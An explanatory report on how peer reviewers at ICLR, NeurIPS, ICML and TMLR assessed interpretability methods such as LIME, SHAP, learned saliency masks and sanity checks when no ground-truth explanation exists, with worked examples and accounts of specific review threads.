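# How peer reviewers have judged interpretability claims that lack ground truth

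## What reviewers can check when the right explanation is unknown

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. An image classifier or a language model computes its answers using a very large set of learned numbers, and nobody wrote down the rule it follows. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a trained model, for instance by marking the parts of an input that mattered or by tracing which internal components carry out a task. When they submit such a method for publication, peer reviewers have to judge whether its explanations are right. The reviewers usually have to do this without ground truth, which is an independently known correct explanation of the model's behaviour.

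Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photo "wolf", and two methods each produce a saliency map, which scores each part of the photo by its supposed importance to the label. One map highlights the animal's muzzle and ears, and the other highlights the snow behind it. The correct label doesn't show which map is right, because the classifier could have used either the animal or the snow. If it learned to rely on snow because the wolves in its training photos stood in snow and the dogs did not, the snow map is more accurate. Most people would still prefer the muzzle map, because the muzzle is where they would look themselves, and they would miss the classifier's fault.

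Such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then defined several measures of disagreement. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the *k* most important features according to each of two explanations, *A* and *B*, and computes the fraction they share:

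$$\text{agreement}(A,B,k)=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

If the two wolf maps share two of their top ten regions, their agreement is 0.2. That number measures how far apart the maps are but doesn't show which is closer to the model. Reviewers start from much the same position as the 24 data scientists to whom Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

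Researchers can test explanations on a model deliberately built with a known flaw. The wolf example comes from such an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. In a test on 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

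This is a planted answer, ground truth that researchers create themselves, and it makes the result much easier to interpret than a gallery of maps would be. But the students saw the same photos twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the rise. Success on a rule this crude is also weak evidence that explanations would help with a classifier whose rule nobody knows, which is when people need them.

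### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that are easy to confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Of the two wolf maps, the muzzle map is more plausible, but the snow map is more faithful if the classifier relies on snow. The worst case they describe is a convincing but wrong explanation, as when a judge mistakes an account of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend for the model's real reasoning.

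They conclude that human opinion of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are also wary of measuring whether explanations help users perform a task. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will find the content words more convincing, so they will trust the model at the right times and do better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided.

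Reviewers are left with indirect evidence, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests then in use to three assumptions. The first is that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. (Two models could, however, reach the same answers by different routes.) The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its outputs are similar, so a map should change little when the photo barely changes. The third is that parts of an input contribute independently of one another. This assumption underlies the deletion test, in which researchers remove the features an explanation calls important and measure how much the model's performance falls. The test can mislead if, in the wolf photo, snow and muzzle are each enough for the label "wolf", because deleting either one changes nothing and the test then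 counts against both maps.

Tests like these are better at refuting explanations than at confirming them. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from the model somewhere, and a determined critic will find where. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than ask whether it is faithful, but they left open how to do so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and the results can change with the task and the model.

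### Three kinds of evaluation

Much of this argument uses slightly older vocabulary. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation in the field relied largely on the idea that you know interpretability when you see it. They classified the alternatives by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their real work. For example, doctors diagnose patients with its help, and researchers measure the quality of the diagnoses. The natural baseline is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. This kind of evaluation is expensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success as strong evidence that a system works as intended.

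Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Researchers might show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, they show participants an input with its explanation and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The husky experiment roughly fits this category.

In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses, without involving people. Deletion tests also belong to this category. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate for kinds of models that human experiments had already validated, but they also allowed it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

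Usefulness and intelligibility must be tested with people, while faithfulness requires a comparison with the model. This distinction largely resolves the apparent disagreement between Doshi-Velez and Kim, who call human evaluation essential, and Jacovi and Goldberg, who want human judgement kept out. It also means that a reviewer's request for "a human study" can refer to very different experiments. Asking people which map they prefer measures plausibility. Forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output, has a right answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the ways to test how well an explanation mimics a model. But a participant who sees a wolf may predict "wolf" without consulting the map, so the experiment needs a control, such as a group that sees the photos without the maps.

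### From submission to decision

Most of these papers went to three annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a journal with a similar process. All four now use OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions and the correspondence about them.

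Reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives scores. At NeurIPS (2026), these run from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall, and reviewers separately rate their own confidence. Reviewers have to consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the methods are appropriate. The general form has no rule about what counts as support for an explanation, so each reviewer decides. The overall scale gives little help, because "limited evaluation" is the example of a weakness under both "borderline accept" and "borderline reject".

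The authors then respond. At this stage, NeurIPS lets them report new results but not upload a revised paper, while ICLR lets them revise the paper itself. Reviewers can ask further questions and change their scores. The reviewers then discuss the paper with the area chair, a researcher who oversees its review, out of the authors' view. The area chair weighs everything in a meta-review and recommends a decision, which more senior chairs check against others. Scores inform this decision but don't determine it, and ICML (2025) told authors that a review's text ultimately matters more than its score.

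A paper without ground truth can still be accepted at any of these venues. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* explain why: authors whose claims go beyond their evidence can either run more experiments or reduce the claims. For example, authors who cannot show that a map reveals why a classifier made its predictions may still be able to show that deleting the marked pixels lowers the classifier's accuracy, and claim only that.

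### Which records are public

Some papers have a review thread, the public record of a submission's reviews, author response, discussion and decision. Whether a paper has one depends on the venue, year and outcome.

| Venue and year | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2017–2025 | Public | Public |
| ICLR, 2026 | Public, with reviews as they stood when discussion began | Same |
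| ICLR, 2027 | Reviews due out 5 November 2026, decisions 16 December | Same |
| NeurIPS, 2019 | Public, beside the paper in the proceedings | Not in the proceedings |
| NeurIPS, 2025 and 2026 | Public | Public only if the authors choose |
| ICML, before 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| ICML, 2025 and 2026 | Public | Public only if the authors choose |
| TMLR, current policy | Public once all reviews are in | Same, since release comes before the decision |

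ICLR has the fullest record. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) draws on 28,358 submissions from 2017 to 2025. Under ICLR's 2027 call for papers, even rejected and withdrawn submissions will stay online with their authors' names. ICLR's chairs say the conference has named every paper's authors at the end of review since it began reviewing in the open.

The record for the 2026 round is less complete. In November 2025, a fault in OpenReview exposed reviewers' names, and some reviewers received threats and offers of bribes. ICLR (2025) responded by giving every paper a new area chair and restoring all review text and scores to their state at the start of the discussion period. As a result, readers cannot tell from that year's reviews whether a reply changed a reviewer's mind.

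NeurIPS published reviews before it moved to OpenReview. The 2019 proceedings page for *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, by Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), links to the reviews, the authors' feedback and the meta-review. Under its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) and 2026 handbook, NeurIPS publishes the same material for accepted papers and lets authors decide for rejected ones. ICML introduced public reviews only in 2025 and kept them in 2026. TMLR makes reviews public as soon as the last one is in.

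These differences produce survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from seeing only the cases that passed a selection. Suppose reviewers receive 100 submissions with attractive saliency maps and no control, reject 80 because the control is missing, and accept 20 for other merits. If only accepted papers have public reviews, a reader finds 20 threads in which someone may have complained about the missing control and the paper was accepted anyway. The reader could easily but wrongly conclude that reviewers do not much mind. Publishing reviews of rejected papers whose authors opt in corrects this only partly, because those authors may differ from the ones who do not.

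Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* that studies of ICLR reviews are protected from this bias because ICLR publishes rejected papers. They add that OpenReview displays only the final version of each review, so a reviewer who raises a score overwrites the earlier one. To compare the versions, they had to save copies before the discussion. An old thread may therefore show a satisfied reviewer but not the original score, unless the reviewer mentioned the change.

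### The choice of cases

The cases below range from saliency methods reviewed in 2017 to sparse autoencoders reviewed up to 2026. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of learned features. The cases were chosen by hand to cover the range of evidence that researchers offered in place of ground truth: deletion tests, human studies, planted answers, and interventions on a model's components. Many of the papers are well known, so the selection favors famous papers as well as accepted ones. Where a review thread is inaccessible, another record, such as the published paper, is used instead, but it is not evidence of what the reviewers wrote.

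Cases chosen this way can show that a reviewer raised a particular objection and that the authors answered it with a particular experiment, but not how often reviewers of interpretability papers raise that objection or whether it has become more common. Measuring that would require systematically coding a representative set of interpretability reviews. The cases are not based on such a coding, and the large statistical studies of ICLR analyze the conference's submissions as a whole. A new experiment in the final version also does not prove that the review prompted it, since the authors may have already planned it.

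## SHAP and learned saliency masks, reviewed in 2017

In 2017 NeurIPS, then called NIPS, accepted two papers on explaining individual predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to split a prediction among the input features. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a second neural network to draw saliency maps for an image classifier. The conference published three reviews of each paper online, without scores or a meta-review. Neither pair of authors had ground truth for the neural networks they explained, so they relied on other evidence, such as theorems and example images.

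### How SHAP splits a prediction

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model *g* that imitates the large one near a single input. It has the form

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, $\phi_i$ is the credit that the feature receives, and $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is missing. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, already produce explanations of this form and differ in how they choose the credits. SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

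In one of the SHAP paper's examples, a model gives a sickness score of 0 to a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 to a patient with only one of them, and 2 to a patient with both. To explain a score of 2, SHAP adds the symptoms one at a time in each possible order and records how much each one changes the score.

| Order | Change from fever | Change from cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
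| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to the score. With more features the calculation is the same average over all orders. For a set *F* of features, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

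The case for this formula rests on three axioms. Local accuracy requires the credits and $\phi_0$ to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a missing feature to get no credit. Consistency requires that a feature's credit not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. Lundberg and Lee built on a 1985 result in game theory to prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three.

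The theorem gives the best explanation of this additive form under the axioms, but an additive explanation can still describe the model badly. "Fever 1, cough 1" implies that a patient with only a fever would score 1, but the model gives that patient 5. The theorem also does not define what it means for a feature to be "missing". Most models cannot run with a feature left out, so SHAP averages the output over values the feature might have taken, often assuming in practice that the features are independent.

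### The evidence for SHAP

Besides proving their theorem, Lundberg and Lee ran three kinds of experiment. One tested Kernel SHAP, a version of LIME reweighted to recover Shapley values. On two decision trees, it estimated those values more accurately than earlier sampling methods did with the same number of model runs. This is good evidence that Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values efficiently, but it doesn't test whether Shapley values are the right target.

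Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide up credit. Thirty people explained the sickness score. Another 52 divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and who as a group had won $1 for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common human answers matched SHAP much more closely than LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the explanations of people who understand the model. That assumption is safer here than with a neural network because the participants knew the whole rule, but knowing how the $5 was won doesn't settle who deserves it. The study measured whether people agree with SHAP's definition of a fair division, on two problems very different from image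 classification.

In the SHAP paper, only the last experiment, a deletion test, compared explanations of a trained neural network. The researchers used each method to choose 20% of the pixels to mask in images of a handwritten 8 so that the network would classify them as a 3. Over 20 images, masking the pixels chosen with methods closer to Shapley values shifted the network's output further towards 3.

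### What the SHAP reviewers wanted

Reviewer 1 wrote the longest of the three reviews that NIPS (2017) published, admiring the theory and Kernel SHAP's efficiency but calling the claim that SHAP explains models better "contentious". The reviewer thought the authors had chosen the human studies to favour SHAP. The reviewer's counterexample is a unit in an image network that outputs zero unless it detects a certain pattern. Given random noise, the unit outputs zero, and a person might say that no pixel mattered, yet SHAP could give positive credit to some pixels and negative credit to others. This objection concerns plausibility, which is the paper's own standard. It shows that SHAP can differ from human intuition, but it doesn't establish that SHAP is wrong about the unit.

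Reviewer 1 criticized the mathematics more heavily. A fast algorithm in the supplement, Max SHAP, computed Shapley values for functions that return their largest input. The reviewer tried it on two inputs, *a* = 10 and *b* = 6, with reference values of 9 and 0 to replace them when missing. Since *b* never exceeds 9, it never affects the result and should get 0, but the algorithm gave it 3. The reviewer also found that the code offered as a proof of Kernel SHAP was incomplete and compared results for one specific model when it should have compared general coefficients. Reviewer 1 also wanted LIME included in the digit experiment. Kernel SHAP and LIME differ only in their weights, so the reviewer did not accept that LIME was unsuitable.

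A preprint that Lundberg and Lee posted in May 2017 contains several of the faults that Reviewer 1 listed, including a missing bracket, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the submission. It leaves LIME out of the digit experiment and proves the Kernel SHAP theorem only for models with up to ten inputs. In the final version, Lundberg and Lee added LIME, adapted to work on single pixels, and referred readers to a proof without that limit. They thanked the NIPS reviewers for significantly improving the work, and Reviewer 1 added a note saying that Lundberg and Lee had dealt with the concerns. However, both versions report the same two human studies. Lundberg and Lee also made the abstract slightly more modest by changing "and" to "and/or" in its claim of better computational performance and better consistency with intuition.

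Reviewer 2 came closest to asking whether the explanations were correct. The reviewer wrote that, as a sanity check, the method should return the same model when that model is already interpretable, and that SHAP's formula for linear models did not seem to do so. For the model *f*(*x*) = 4*x*, where *x* is 0 or 1 equally often, one might expect *x* = 1 to get a credit of 4. The formula instead multiplies the weight by the distance from the average, which gives 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. A credit of 2 would be correct if it were added to the average prediction, which is also 2, because SHAP explains how a prediction departs from that average. But the paper's formula sets $\phi_0$ to the model's constant term, which is 0 here, so the total is 2 instead of 4. This violates local accuracy, one of the axioms that formed the paper's main argument. The preprint and the final version give the same formula.

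Reviewer 3 called the paper technically sound, "with detailed proofs and supportive experiments", while Reviewer 1 had a very different view of the proofs. Reviewer 3 asked for clearer algorithms, a discussion of accuracy versus speed, and a link to methods based on gradients (how sharply the output responds to each input). None of the three reviewers asked for a test on a trained network with a planted answer.

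### How a network learns to draw masks

Dabkowski and Gal's method starts from an intuitive definition of saliency. The important part of a photo should be small, the classifier should recognise the object from that part alone, and it should fail to recognise the object once that part is gone. In their May 2017 preprint, Dabkowski and Gal turn this into a quantity to minimise. A mask gives each pixel of a photo a number between 0 and 1, and its cost for a class such as "polar bear" is

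$$\text{cost}=\lambda_1 R+\lambda_2 A-\log p_{\text{kept}}+\lambda_3\,(p_{\text{rest}})^{\lambda_4}$$

*R* measures how ragged the mask is, and *A* is its average value, which is higher for larger masks. The classifier gives "polar bear" the probability $p_{\text{kept}}$ when given only the pixels the mask selects, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ when given only the others. In both cases, a blurred copy of the photo or noisy colour fills the gaps. The third term is low when the classifier recognises the bear from the selected pixels, and the last is low when it cannot recognise the bear from the rest. The λs set the balance between the terms.

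Other researchers had searched for such a mask separately for each photo. This is slow, and it can produce masks that fool the classifier with faint patterns and reveal nothing about what the classifier normally uses. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a network on 250,000 photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to produce low-loss masks in one step. The network processes more than a hundred photos per second. Its first layers come from ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photos, and stay fixed during training.

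The drawback of this speed is that the masking network no longer uses the classifier once training ends. It predicts which parts of a new photo would be important to the classifier, based on what was important in other photos.

### How they scored the masks

The preprint has many example images. Dabkowski and Gal compare their masks with the alternatives on four photos and conclude that theirs are clearly better. They praise the masks as sharp and precise enough to cut out the objects, which are qualities that make a mask look plausible.

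They also used two numerical scores. For localisation, they drew the tightest box around each mask and counted an error unless it overlapped sufficiently with a box that ImageNet supplies for the object. Their own saliency metric crops the photo to the box around the mask, enlarges the crop and gives it to the classifier:

$$s=\log(\max(a,0.05))-\log(p)$$

Here *a* is the crop's share of the photo's area and *p* is the probability the classifier gives the right class, so lower scores are better. A crop of a quarter of the photo that leaves *p* at 0.8 scores about −1.16, while the whole photo with the same *p* scores 0.22. The results below are for GoogLeNet, one of three classifiers they explained.

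| Source of the box | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's object boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
| Masking network | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop, an earlier method | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Box in the centre, half the photo's area | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole photo | 59.7% | 1.366 |

The centre box is a useful control because it ignores both the photo and the classifier. It still had a lower localisation error than two published methods, which suggests that a method can do fairly well on this test just because photographers tend to put objects in the middle.

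Localisation tests compare a saliency map with the object's known position, but the classifier may rely on something other than the object. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, a possibility Dabkowski and Gal raise in their introduction, a faithful map would highlight the snow and fail the test. The saliency metric is better in this respect because it depends on whether the classifier recognises the cropped image.

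### What the mask reviewers wanted

In the reviews on the NIPS page for this paper, Reviewer 1 says that the paper measures saliency only indirectly, and that localising the object well does not necessarily mean good saliency when the classifier depends on context. The saliency metric was also flawed, because enlarging a small crop changes the object's size and proportions, which alone may make a classifier fail. The reviewer also asked how much the masks depended on the design of the masking network.

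The authors' response made Reviewer 1 more worried. In a revised review, the reviewer wrote that the response hinted at a strong dependence on the masking network, and that it was no longer clear which network's saliency the masks showed. The reviewer had earlier called the paper borderline, and now considered it fit to publish if the authors discussed these effects properly, but wrote that otherwise "it should not be published".

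This was the most direct question about faithfulness in any of the six reviews, and the preprint contains little that could answer it. Dabkowski and Gal report that the masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, with localisation errors of 36.9% and 36.7%. The two classifiers may rely on the same things, but the masks could also be similar because both masking networks were built on the same pre-trained layers, which already carry a good deal of information about where objects are. Dabkowski and Gal did train one masking network from scratch, on a set of tiny images, and took its clear masks as a sign that the pre-trained layers were unnecessary. However, a mask can be clear without showing what the classifier relies on. One control would have been to train a masking network on a classifier with random weights and check whether its masks still outlined the objects. Adebayo, Gilmer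 and colleagues applied randomisation tests to saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

The other two reviewers said little about faithfulness. Reviewer 2 found it interesting that the method worked so well, and asked which applications needed such speed and which kinds of object the classifier recognised from biased backgrounds. The last question is a good use for a saliency map, but it assumes that the map is right. Reviewer 3 asked whether the speed included resizing the photos, how the method would handle larger photos and small objects, and whether the evaluation could include more of the rival methods. Reviewer 3 also wrote that the paper appeared technically correct, but had not checked it completely.

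### Tests on models simple enough to understand

Reviewer 2's question about SHAP was based on the idea of testing a method where the correct output is already known. Two other papers from the same period take up that idea. This report uses the published papers in place of their ICLR review threads.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), which Hooker, Adebayo and colleagues presented at a NIPS workshop, compares saliency maps from two networks. The researchers add a constant to every input of the second network and adjust its bias, a fixed number added inside the network, to cancel the constant. Suppose the first network computes 2*x* and receives 3, while the second computes 2*x* − 20 and receives 13. Both output 6 and respond identically to any change in the input, so the researchers argue that the two networks' saliency maps should be identical too. Several methods failed this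 test. For example, multiplying the input by its weight gives 6 for the first network and 26 for the second.

This test checks whether two maps match without comparing either to a correct map, so a method can pass and still be wrong. A failure may come from the choice of reference input. Some methods measure importance relative to a reference, and if it stays at 0 while the data shift by 10, the result changes from 2 × (3 − 0) = 6 to 2 × (13 − 0) = 26. Moving the reference to 10 restores the 6. SHAP's formula for linear models moves the reference automatically, because it uses the average input, which shifts with the data.

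Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2018), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, which ICLR accepted, used linear models and generated the data themselves, so they knew which part carried the signal and what the right explanation was. Suppose a model has to recover a signal *y* from two inputs, $x_1=y+\varepsilon$ and $x_2=\varepsilon$, where ε is noise. It can do this by computing $x_1-x_2$. The weights, 1 and −1, are equally large, although $x_2$ contains no signal and only cancels the noise. DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, two methods then in use on deep networks, return these weights when the model is linear. Kindermans and colleagues argued that if a method fails on a linear model, there is little reason to trust it on a network with millions of parameters. Their own methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, estimate from the data how each input varies with the output, and so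 attribute the output entirely to $x_1$.

Even for a model that only subtracts one input from another, the right attribution depends on the question. If *y* is 3 and ε is 5, the inputs are $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 5$, and the output is $x_1 - x_2 = 3$. PatternAttribution credits $x_1$ with 3 and $x_2$ with 0, which correctly locates the signal. But the model does use $x_2$, since replacing it with 0 raises the output to 8. SHAP's linear formula, which treats the inputs as independent, gives credits of 8 and −5 if both inputs average zero, and these correctly describe the model's arithmetic. Both methods have a mathematical justification.

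## Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps, reviewed in 2018

A linear model is small enough for researchers to work out what an explanation of it should look like, but nobody can do that for a deep image classifier. Adebayo and colleagues therefore looked for a requirement that any correct explanation of such a network must meet. A saliency map that reflects what a network learned should change when someone destroys that learning. An edge detector, a program that traces the sharp transitions in a photo, fails this requirement because it doesn't use a network at all. It can still draw a convincing outline of a bird, and the maps from some saliency methods looked strikingly similar to its output.

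### Two ways to destroy what a network learned

An image classifier passes a photo through a stack of layers, from the pixels at the bottom to the class scores at the top. In the weight test, researchers compute a saliency map for the trained network, replace the top layer's weights with random numbers, and compute the map again. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps to Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

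For the label test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 7 might be labelled "2", and train a second network until it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. It can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, researchers can't use those maps to learn how real digits relate to their labels.

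Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. One that Adebayo and colleagues used is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. For *n* pixels without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel *i*'s ranks in the two maps. Take a photo with four pixels, which the original map ranks (4, 3, 2, 1), with 4 for the most important. If the map becomes (4, 3, 1, 2) after randomisation, two pixels have each moved by one rank. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If it becomes (2, 4, 1, 3), they add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and ρ is 1 − 60/60 = 0. A method that ignores the weights would stay near 1 however many layers the researchers randomised.

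For natural photos, the researchers also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure based on edge directions. As a control, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photos with maps of random noise. The average similarities were all within 0.005 of zero, so a high score on those photos means that two maps have something in common.

The main results of the weight test, as the 2018 version of the paper gave them, were these:

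| Method | How it scores a pixel | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How sharply the class score responds to the pixel | Changed at once |
| GradCAM | Combines the patterns detected by the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the class score | Changed at once |
| Guided Backprop | Like the gradient, but discards negative values on the way down through the layers | Stayed very similar |
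| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop scores | Stayed very similar |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient on a path from a black image to the photo, then multiplies it by the pixel's value | Stayed very similar |

In the label test, too, some methods produced similar maps whether the model was trained on real or randomized labels. The researchers suspected that maps from methods such as Integrated Gradients stay similar because these methods multiply gradients by the pixel values. When they multiplied an image of a digit by random numbers instead of gradients, the digit still dominated the result.

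### Three reviews with different complaints

NeurIPS published the three reviews of Adebayo and colleagues' paper but not the authors' reply. Reviewer 1 gave the paper a 7 for novelty and potential impact. Because of flaws in the experiments and the presentation, however, the reviewer would not have argued very hard against rejection.

Reviewer 1 also wrote that the method "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones". An edge detector that added a little random noise whenever the weights changed would differ from one network to the next, but would be no better as an explanation. Even so, the reviewer wanted "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" to present its approach as a single named metric that other papers "could cite and optimize for". The reviewer predicted that optimising for it would help, but would not get the field much further.

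Reviewer 1's other large question was what users are supposed to conclude from these maps, and how anyone can be confident that they will conclude the right things. The reviewer thought the paper should discuss this even if its checks did nothing to identify methods that people find easier to use. Randomising weights can't answer the question, because the test involves no users, and a map that depends closely on the weights could still mislead everyone who looks at it.

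All three reviewers objected to the comparison with edge detectors. Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps had analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter over the image and adds up the results. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding filter positions are active. That pattern differs between edges and uniform areas, so edges show up in the map. Reviewer 1 called this analysis "rather hand wavy" and wanted to see the output of real edge detectors for comparison. Reviewer 2 was not surprised that the maps resembled edges, because neural networks do process edges, and asked for a simple correlation between the two. Reviewer 3 argued that a network with one convolutional layer more or less is an edge detector, so a map full of edges might be a correct explanation of it.

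That is the best of the three objections, because it applies to the logic of the tests as well as to this one example. A map's similarity to an edge detector's output counts against the map only if the network relies on something other than edges, and nobody knew what the larger networks relied on.

Reviewer 3 was also unconvinced by the label test. A network memorising images with arbitrary labels may pick out the same features as a network that learns to classify them, such as the strokes of a digit, so similar maps for the two networks could both be faithful. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see a difference, which is a weaker standard than requiring every valid method to show one.

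Reviewer 2 considered both tests sound and easy to use but placed the paper "marginally below acceptance". The reviewer objected that the paper relied too much on visual inspection, left out numbers that would have been easy to obtain, and used its discussion section to present new experiments instead of interpreting the earlier ones. The criticism of visual inspection is fair, since the paper's main warning was against trusting a saliency map's appearance.

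### What the authors changed

Reviewer 3 was willing to argue that the paper should definitely appear if the authors included methods designed to overcome the known weaknesses of gradients, such as PatternNet, and stated which methods they recommended. After the reply, the reviewer was pleased that the authors had added methods and some results on ImageNet, and raised the score to 8, but still wanted a thorough discussion of the label test. The other two reviews contain no note about the reply.

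The preprint that Adebayo and colleagues posted in October 2018 includes several experiments that match the reviewers' requests. Its appendix randomises the layers from the bottom up, as Reviewer 1 had suggested. It also applies the weight test to DeepLIFT and to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The preprint tests a method that searches for a mask, but not PatternNet. Adebayo and colleagues made no recommendation either, and called the work a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

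Adebayo and colleagues also kept their strongest claim in the published abstract, which still describes some methods as "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". Reviewer 1 had asked them to write "model parameters" instead of referring to properties of the model, because a map that ignores the weights can still depend on the network's architecture. The body of the preprint does discuss this point.

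An earlier version of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" said that randomising a network's weights left Guided Backprop completely unaffected. That was too strong. Randomising the lower layers does distort the method's maps, and the notes that Adebayo and colleagues keep with their code now include a correction. They maintain that the overall findings stand, because the method's maps still don't depend on the higher layers, and its map of a fully randomised network still looks much like the photo. Reviewer 1 had noticed that the paper described Guided Backprop incorrectly, and asked, "Was the implementation correct?" The reviewer also pointed out that the Guided GradCAM maps looked identical to the Guided Backprop maps, pixel for pixel, which should have been impossible. The correction doesn't mention the review, so it is unclear whether the reviewer's question led to it.

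### Black pixels and missing signs

In June, before the conference made its decisions, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) publicly criticized an earlier workshop version of the work in *A Note about*. They had helped invent Integrated Gradients, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument is easy to check.

Integrated Gradients compares an image with a black one, so a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the network's weights. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. Most pixels therefore score zero in both of any two maps of the same digit, and these ties push the rank correlation towards 1. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and the maps from two networks rank the other two in opposite orders. The rank correlation is still 0.98, even though the maps disagree on the only pixels where they could differ.

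The researchers had also dropped the signs of the scores, so a pixel that counted strongly for "8" in the trained network and strongly against it in the random one looked unchanged. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as they randomised the network. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell sharply as soon as they randomised the top layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining similarity comes from multiplying by the pixel values, since two maps made from the same digit and random gradients correlate at 0.42 on average.

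They did not claim that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy, only that this test had not shown it to be untrustworthy. Reviewer 3 had made part of the same point, writing that methods of this type give black a special role and that MNIST, with its large black areas, exaggerates the effect. Reviewer 1 asked which rank correlation the paper used. None of the reviewers objected to dropping the signs. The control with random noise could not have exposed the problem of black pixels, because the researchers ran it on ImageNet photos.

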